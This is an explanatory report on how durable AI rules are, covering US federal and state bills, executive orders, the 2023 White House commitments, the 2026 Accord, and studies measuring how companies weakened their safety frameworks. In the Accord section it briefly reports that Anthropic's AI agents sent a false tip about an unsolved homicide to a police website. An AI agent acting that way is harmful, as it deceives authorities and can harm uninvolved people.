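Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill and discussed it with congressional staff, and Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. Frontier AI legislation usually concerns what developers must disclose, but this draft would also have let the government stop a model. According to a Russian press account of the leak, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, the government could have done so only if the risk was foreseeable and immediate and the possible harm exceeded $1 billion or included death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court for the ban, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model on its own authority.

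Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They objected to its limits on the states and to its provisions on evaluators, which would have let developers pay evaluators directly and set no common licensing standard. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected that the draft's definition of a frontier system would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

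On October 18 Anthropic's head of federal policy conceded that the wording on preemption had not been precise enough and promised to revise it, but he did not publish a new text. He said the company would also reconsider the harm thresholds, clarify how the government could block a dangerous model and propose rules to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a much stronger law. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wants regulators to be able to block a model's release, and even a company's internal training or use of it. He argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. His blog post sets out only principles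 and leaves open the questions that drew criticism in October, such as how bad a risk must be before a regulator can act.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes a ceiling less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

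| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Blocks most state regulation for ten years | Removed by the Senate on July 1, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Freezes regulation of AI development for three years | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Ceiling on developers' duties in three areas | Not enacted; lapses when this Congress ends in early January |
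| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Floor; displaces only weaker state laws | Outline published, full text not released |
| Anthropic's draft | Limits state powers, on terms the company has promised to revise | Revised text not released |

Democrats cannot enact a federal minimum standard for AI alone, even with a majority. They will have 56 senators, four short of the number needed to close debate on most bills, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. His administration has spent a year opposing state AI laws, so he seems unlikely to sign a bill that protects the strictest ones. A federal limit on how strict state laws can be would also need Democratic votes. Unless the two parties make a deal, the states will probably keep their laws through 2027.

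The election may also lead to more state laws that Congress could preempt. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

### Laws that grew stricter, and a Canadian bill that lapsed

Some legislatures have gone further than industry wanted. By June 2026 Illinois had approved SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo outside evaluation. California and New York had both considered and dropped that requirement. Michigan has a similar bill, though CSIS says it is not close to final approval. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, but he signed it.

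These cases show that industry opposition does not always succeed, and the Illinois bill passed while the White House was threatening to sue states over their AI laws. It is too early to tell whether strict duties will last, because the Connecticut and Illinois measures are only months old. Colorado's original act also looked like a victory for regulation a few months after Polis signed it.

Canada's proposed AI statute never passed. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later, which businesses and civil society groups criticized. The minister proposed extensive amendments in 2023, and a parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025. Prorogation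 ends a parliamentary session and any unfinished government bills, so C-27 died without being voted down. Trudeau had ended the session because of a crisis over his leadership that was unrelated to AI.

### Modest bills pass more easily

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or roughly one in nine, became law. The bills that pass are unlikely to be a random sample. CSIS compared six state frontier bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic had published to influence the debate. It concluded that the most demanding approaches failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

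California provides the clearest comparison because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown requirement.

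This selection can make AI statutes look more durable than they are. Suppose legislatures consider 100 demanding bills and 100 modest ones, and pass 10 of the demanding bills and 60 of the modest ones. If they later weaken 40% of the demanding statutes and 5% of the modest ones, they will have weakened 4 demanding statutes and 3 modest ones, or 7 out of 70. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that an AI statute has a 90% chance of surviving intact, when a demanding one has a 60% chance. These numbers are invented, but any similar pattern would produce the same error.

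The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's original act required companies to do much that they were not already doing, and legislators delayed or replaced both. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which overlap considerably with what leading developers had already promised, started on time. But these are only a few cases, and SB 1047 is the only one of the six state bills in the CSIS comparison that had been defeated. Newsom also gave a reason for his veto besides the cost to industry, saying that the bill singled out models by their size and expense when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

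The pattern also does not prove that companies control the outcome. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other. Legislators may copy existing practice because it shows that a duty is workable, and companies may have adopted some practices because they expected regulation. A law that requires only what companies already do can still become important if they later want to stop. Until then, nobody has a strong reason to lobby against it, so it remains largely untested.

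Illinois should provide a better test of whether demanding AI statutes last. The fights over outside evaluation in California and New York suggest that developers see it as a substantial burden, so they have a reason to seek the removal of Illinois's requirement, either through the state legislature or through a federal limit on state AI laws. If the requirement is still in force after several rounds of audits, that will be better evidence that such statutes can last than the survival of any number of disclosure laws.

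## Executive orders, agency rules and government pacts with AI companies

A US president can end many federal AI requirements without a vote in Congress, as happened with parts of the 2023 executive order on AI.

### From signature to revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to private companies. For that part, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Under the order, companies training models above the 10^26 threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests.

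In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the reporting duty still depended on the order and ended with it. The Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, listed the sharing of safety test results among the requirements that Trump's administration cancelled. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, so a later president could demand the same reports in a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

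Revoking an order does not automatically cancel the guidance and agreements agencies made under it. Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office's rules on how agencies use AI therefore stayed in force until April.

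Agreements with companies also survived the revocation. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it kept working with both companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the revocation also did not undo the promises companies made to Biden's White House in 2023.

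The Commerce Department's reporting rule might not have lasted long even if the department had finished it. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a different rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

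### Duties on the government's own use of AI

The budget office's rules allow a closer comparison because they contain several duties in one document, and a later administration treated those duties differently. The rules cover AI that federal agencies use themselves, such as software that helps decide benefits claims.

In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump ordered agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. In March 2024, a budget office memorandum added duties towards the people affected by those uses. Another memorandum replaced it in April 2025. The table follows Gaikwad and colleagues' account.

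| Duty on agencies | From December 2020 | From March 2024 | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List their AI uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that AI was involved | No | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out | No | Yes | No |
| Provide human review or oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offer an appeal | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who loses a benefit because of a software error can still appeal, but may not find out that software was involved. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that an appeal is hard to use without that knowledge. The notice and opt-out duties also had little time to become routine, because the budget office removed them four months after the December 1, 2024, deadline for agencies to meet them.

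### Whether the form of a rule decides how long it lasts

From this history and from examples in Canada and the EU, Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that the form of an instrument determines how long a protection lasts. Executive rules that made the government's AI visible, such as the inventory, came quickly and lasted across administrations. Executive rules that gave people recourse, meaning a way to challenge a decision and have it corrected, also came quickly but were easy to revoke. Recourse in statutes took longer to arrive but lasted.

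The federal memoranda only partly support this. Notice, opt-out, human review and appeal all came from one memorandum, with one author and the same legal force, yet the budget office dropped two and kept the other two. Officials could remove notice without asking Congress because the requirement was in a memorandum, but that doesn't explain why they removed notice and kept appeals.

One plausible reason is cost, since an agency has to notify everyone whom a system affects but handles an appeal only when somebody files one. The inventory helps officials manage their own software, and Trump had started it himself, so its survival under him is not surprising.

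By then, a statute also required the inventory. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories for five years, and neither Biden's budget office nor Trump's could have abolished them alone. The inventory's survival may therefore be better evidence that statutes last than that executive rules do. The five years run out in early 2028, which will provide a better test.

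In Canada, people's recourse against automated federal decisions depends on a directive from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that can amend it without Parliament. Gaikwad and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025. The directive has been in force since 2019 and has outlasted the bill, but this does not show that it is secure. The Liberals were in government when it took effect and won again in 2025, so it had not yet faced a new governing party that might want to remove it.

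The evidence that recourse in statutes lasts is also limited. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before anyone could use them. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI Act before it applied, though this case partly supports the paper's argument because recourse survived even as legislators removed other duties. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the replacement law still gives consumers notice, correction and human review, which the attorney general enforces.

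These few cases come from a discussion section, and the paper does not measure how long rules last. Its main study, of North Carolina, gives a more convincing reason why executive duties are fragile. A state policy tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but says it creates no enforceable right, so only an agency's superiors can insist on the notice. If they withdraw the duty, nobody outside the government has a legal claim to keep it.

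Agencies may also fail to carry out requirements that remain in force. Lawrence, Cui and Ho used public records to check whether the government had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, in a 2023 review cited by Gaikwad and colleagues. They could confirm this for fewer than 40% of the requirements. The government may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

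A president can also ask companies for promises instead of ordering them to do something. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using their own staff and outsiders
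- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety
- research the risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems and help people to understand it

The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have released its most capable model yet without being covered by the July version, but the September version would have applied.

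Companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, objected at the time that there were "no teeth here", according to Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*. Wildeford partly defends such commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do, so a promise that becomes common practice can gain some legal weight. He adds that a company can withdraw whenever it likes, and may face no consequences if the public and governments are not paying attention.

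The commitments that the Biden administration obtained did not expire when it left office, because the companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Biden's White House had also promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but nothing obliged Trump's White House to do the same.

### How well companies kept them

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by December 31, 2024. A company received one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

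The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices better matched the commitments.

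The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for model weights, the weakest item, while its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the paper's other findings. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five earned at most two points each, so the average could not have exceeded 10 out of 48, or about 21%.

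A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It might guard its weights well but publish nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, and the commitment did not require it to publish anything. Other scores were too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on identifying AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so could earn points without doing anything. The other half averaged 83.9%.

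The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no earlier scores and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. Its evidence ends three weeks before Biden left office, so it cannot show whether companies did less afterwards.

### The 2026 Accord

Trump's second administration eventually made its own arrangements with AI companies. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September an advocacy coalition asked the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. The coalition argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own rules.

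On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The public text is only 308 words long. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and to keep them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

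Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports in the 2023 commitments. But it adds board oversight and an outside audit of each company's controls, neither of which was among the eight commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 Accord, while xAI signed only the Accord.

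Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Companies choose their own auditors, who need no particular qualifications, and do not have to publish the results. A company could release a model despite a damning audit and tell nobody, so the public might never learn of the breach or have a chance to punish it.

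The administration has sometimes described the companies' obligations as stronger than this. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional", KSL reports. Yet the Accord's four layers of control include no duty to notify the government. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to consider, among other questions, whether to create such a duty in law, according to media accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

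Trump announced the task force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report. After its first meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative. A later president could therefore disband the task force, and it would stop asking the companies about their progress.

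The Accord gained deadlines on December 3, when officials met the companies again. According to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies committed to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They promised only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. On this schedule, an auditor could start work a month before the company has finished its standards.

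The deadlines appear in the White House's statement, not in the text the companies signed, so the two sides could change them without amending the Accord. The statement, as reported, sets no penalty for missing a deadline. If the companies keep the audits private, researchers will have to judge compliance from what the companies choose to publish, as Wang and colleagues did.

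## Measurements of change in company safety frameworks

The wording of the 2023 White House commitments stayed fixed, which made it possible to score companies against them. Companies revise their own safety frameworks far more often. METR lists an intention to update the policy periodically among the elements the frameworks share, so a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Someone relying on a framework needs to know which commitments a revision changed, whether it strengthened or weakened them, and whether the company told readers about the changes.

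Zhu set out to count this across the industry, starting with every public version of the frameworks of twelve companies.

### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Five of the twelve companies have published only one version of their safety framework. The other seven have made 19 revisions in total. Anthropic has nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver have two each.

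Zhu also collected the companies' own accounts of what they changed in each revision. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five revisions. For six others, companies published a list of changes, and for four they described the revision in prose, usually in an announcement. The remaining four, all by xAI, have no account.

Zhu traced twelve revisions in detail: xAI's four and eight that came with a list or a prose account. Zhu treated the five revisions with marked-up comparisons as fully visible. Zhu identified 710 commitments through this tracing, including ones that companies had added. The wording of a commitment could be as firm as "must" or as loose as "may".

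Zhu classed each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Replacing "will" with "intend to" or "may" counted as weakening. Shortening a list that began with "including" counted as a material change, because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but shortening a list of examples did not. If a company had tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu classed it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

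Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's 2026 changelog states that the company's response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It told readers that it was "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews would become less frequent, so this change was only partly announced. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Zhu coded that change as silent because the company's account never mentioned the list.

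The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent. There are two versions of the rate:

- Strict rate = (S + P) / M
- Lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between version 2.2 and version 3.0, which it adopted in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) on a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) on a lenient count, which leaves them out.

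This calculation weights every change equally. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and that counts as one announced change. Microsoft's less frequent reviews count as one too. A company that explained its most important change and omitted thirty minor ones would have a worse rate than a company that explained the minor ones and omitted the important one.

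The rules can also count a change as announced when the company described it only in general terms. Version 3.0 removed a promise to delete model weights as a security measure. Zhu coded the removal as announced because Anthropic had said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Someone who read only the announcement would know that Anthropic had loosened some of its hardest promises, but would have to compare the two versions to learn that this was one of them.

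### How much the companies' accounts left out

The table covers the eight traced revisions for which the company published an account.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
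| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

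In their own accounts, the companies did not disclose 64% of the material changes on the strict reading, and 30% on the lenient reading. For about a third of the changes, the company named the subject but did not say what had happened to the commitment.

xAI has no rate because it published no accounts to compare with its texts. Its four revisions contained another 88 material changes. Leaving them out makes the industry look more open than it was. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

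Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but did not fully identify 58 of its 86 changes. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate of the eight accounts.

Lists did slightly better than prose, with a strict rate of 61% compared with 70%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as prose, 13% produce a gap at least as large. Accounts with more separate items also tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern.

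As a check, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's marked-up revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The markup showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two short written summaries together covered only three. For the other two, a reader would still have had to work out whether Anthropic had tightened or loosened the commitment, because the markup shows only where words changed.

Some edits fall outside the rate because companies made them without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or link, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, which limited the framework to models that exceed the existing frontier. Both files were labeled "version 1.1", so copies downloaded a few weeks apart could contain different commitments.

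Since January 2026, California has required companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but their accounts of changes have not visibly improved. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the requirement took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

### The direction of the changes

The twelve traced revisions contained 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is about 75% without the eight moves, and 70% without the changes that partly tightened and partly loosened a commitment. The result does not depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67% and 78% when each is left out in turn.

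Three revisions went against the trend. In Google DeepMind's version 3.1, 6 of the 16 changes to existing commitments weakened them, as did 11 of 24 in Meta's version 2 and 1 of 4 in xAI's December 2025 revision.

The companies weakened about 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions. The 75% figure is higher because it excludes the many commitments they left unchanged. They also added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's revision. The count does not show whether these additions made up for the weakening, because an added commitment may be trivial or important.

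Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 62% of new commitments and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions. The exception is Anthropic's first revision, in which 45% of weakenings and 60% of strengthenings were silent.

Some of those seven cases are weak evidence. OpenAI's revision strengthened only two commitments. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 75% of the strengthenings, of which there were only four.

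The difference also almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, meaning the company left them out altogether. The difference comes from partly announced changes, where the company mentioned the subject without giving the direction. These made up 37% of weakenings but 22% of strengthenings.

In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind revised its framework's threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

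The revision removed the fixed baseline as well as the "2x" figure. Removing "2x" alone might not count as a change, because the company could say it was only an example, and Zhu's rules ignore changes to examples that leave the rule itself unaltered. But without a fixed baseline, the threshold is unclear. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and has since risen to 1.5. Doubling the old baseline gives a threshold of 2, while doubling the recent rate gives 3. The new wording does not specify which period to use or how large an increase is "substantial". The revision also deleted the word "can", which narrowed the rule from models that people could use to accelerate research in version 2.0 to models that they had already used that way in version 3.0.

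Zhu considers two explanations for why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argued that specialisation prevents anyone in a large organisation from seeing the sum of its small deviations. If the same thing happens in AI companies, the staff who write a changelog will record what they set out to change and overlook the rest. That would explain gaps in the changelog, but not the difference between weakenings and strengthenings. Other researchers have argued that the formal structure organisations show to outsiders differs from what they do, and such an organisation might well say less about what it loosens.

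Zhu thinks the second explanation better fits which changes the changelogs leave out, but does not claim that anyone hid them on purpose. People who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Because the difference is so small on the lenient reading, the evidence for a tendency to hide bad news is modest.

### How far to trust the coding

All of these figures depend on one author's coding rules. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Further runs of the model produced different codes for 249 commitments, and Zhu re-examined those too. No other person independently coded any of the commitments.

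Claude is made by Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, close to the overall 64%, so the results don't obviously favour the company. But the re-examination helped Anthropic more than the other companies on the lenient measure, cutting its silent changes by 56%, from 89 to 39, and theirs by 31%. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic's accounts are long and mention many subjects, so a closer reading would turn up more partial announcements. Independent human coders could test this.

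Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 commitments. They nearly always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went, but agreed much less about whether the company had announced it. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On announcements, the two models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

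Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and they affected the results less than the alpha scores suggest. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. The share of weakenings was 78% and 77% under the models' codes and 85% under Zhu's. Zhu's codes were less favorable to the companies on both measures, but the differences were too small to reverse either finding. However, all the models come from one developer and used the same codebook, so they might share the same mistakes.

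The strict rate was more stable, at 67% before the re-examination and 64% after it. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because about 80 changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The size of that drop is a reason to quote the 30% figure with caution.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company changes four commitments in its security section and clearly announces one of them. Counting each commitment separately gives a strict rate of 75%. If one announcement is enough for the whole section to count as announced, the rate is zero. When Zhu recalculated the results by section in this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The strict rate was 58% when a section counted as silent if more than half of its changes were silent.

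The rate by commitment is more useful to a biosecurity researcher who cares about one particular commitment, while an investor who wants to know which parts of a framework to reread might prefer the rate by section.

Nobody can yet say whether 64% is unusually high. The study does not compare the frameworks with other documents that regulators rely on, such as banks' risk policies. The closest precedent, a study of more than a million website privacy policies, did not check the texts against the companies' own accounts of their changes. If changelogs in other industries leave out just as much, the AI companies' record would be ordinary, but readers would still be missing the same information.

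### Expert scores of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' scores for the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, rather than a count of changes. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Discretionary wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

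The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational and which draw on standards that older industries took decades to develop. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could score much higher using practices that already exist.

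The scoring involved judgment, though several researchers reviewed each score and published their reasons. All of them worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. They disclosed this, but it may have affected G42's score of 24%, which was the third highest.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues lowered some of the companies' scores. xAI had promised to have outside teams test its safeguards, but its later version said only that it "may" give such teams or government agencies unredacted copies of what it publishes. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to use, but its later version said it would do so if it considered that necessary. Google DeepMind also lost points for removing the "2x" figure and its baseline.

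Stelling and colleagues noted that a company might make such changes because it has learned that an early promise was badly designed, or might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. They argued that without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting or backing away from its promises. They cited Anthropic's public reasoning for version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining its changes.

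Scores like these go out of date when a company revises its framework. Anthropic was the only company to score 100% for how often it promised to test its models, because version 2.2 of its framework set both a time interval and a trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Version 3.0 dropped the computing trigger, and Zhu found that Anthropic announced its new reporting schedule without mentioning this change. Naver had the second-highest score, 90%, for promising quarterly tests and an extra test after a sixfold rise in performance, but it replaced that rule in July 2026.

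### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more of what companies do, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already happened, governance and safety frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from published documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

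Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is probably correct, because a C+ corresponds to 2.3 and the other grades in the table are rounded down. Axios also reported a C in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

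The most important finding for durability is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made the promise depend on what their competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several panel members share its concerns. Reviewers with a different view of the danger might give the companies higher grades on the same evidence. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave safety controls to the businesses using them. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split between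 an A and an F. The finding about pauses is easier to check than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

### Where counting and grading agree

Five companies appear in all three studies. The table lists their 2025 framework scores, their July 2026 grades, and the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Some company totals combine several revisions.

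| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 103 of 117 (88%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 43 of 66 (65%) |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-rated frameworks in both sets of expert grades, but also the highest shares of weakening. These results are compatible because experts grade how much a framework promises, while Zhu measures whether the company has strengthened or weakened those promises. A company with many specific promises has more to weaken, whereas a vague framework could stay unchanged for years and still get low grades.

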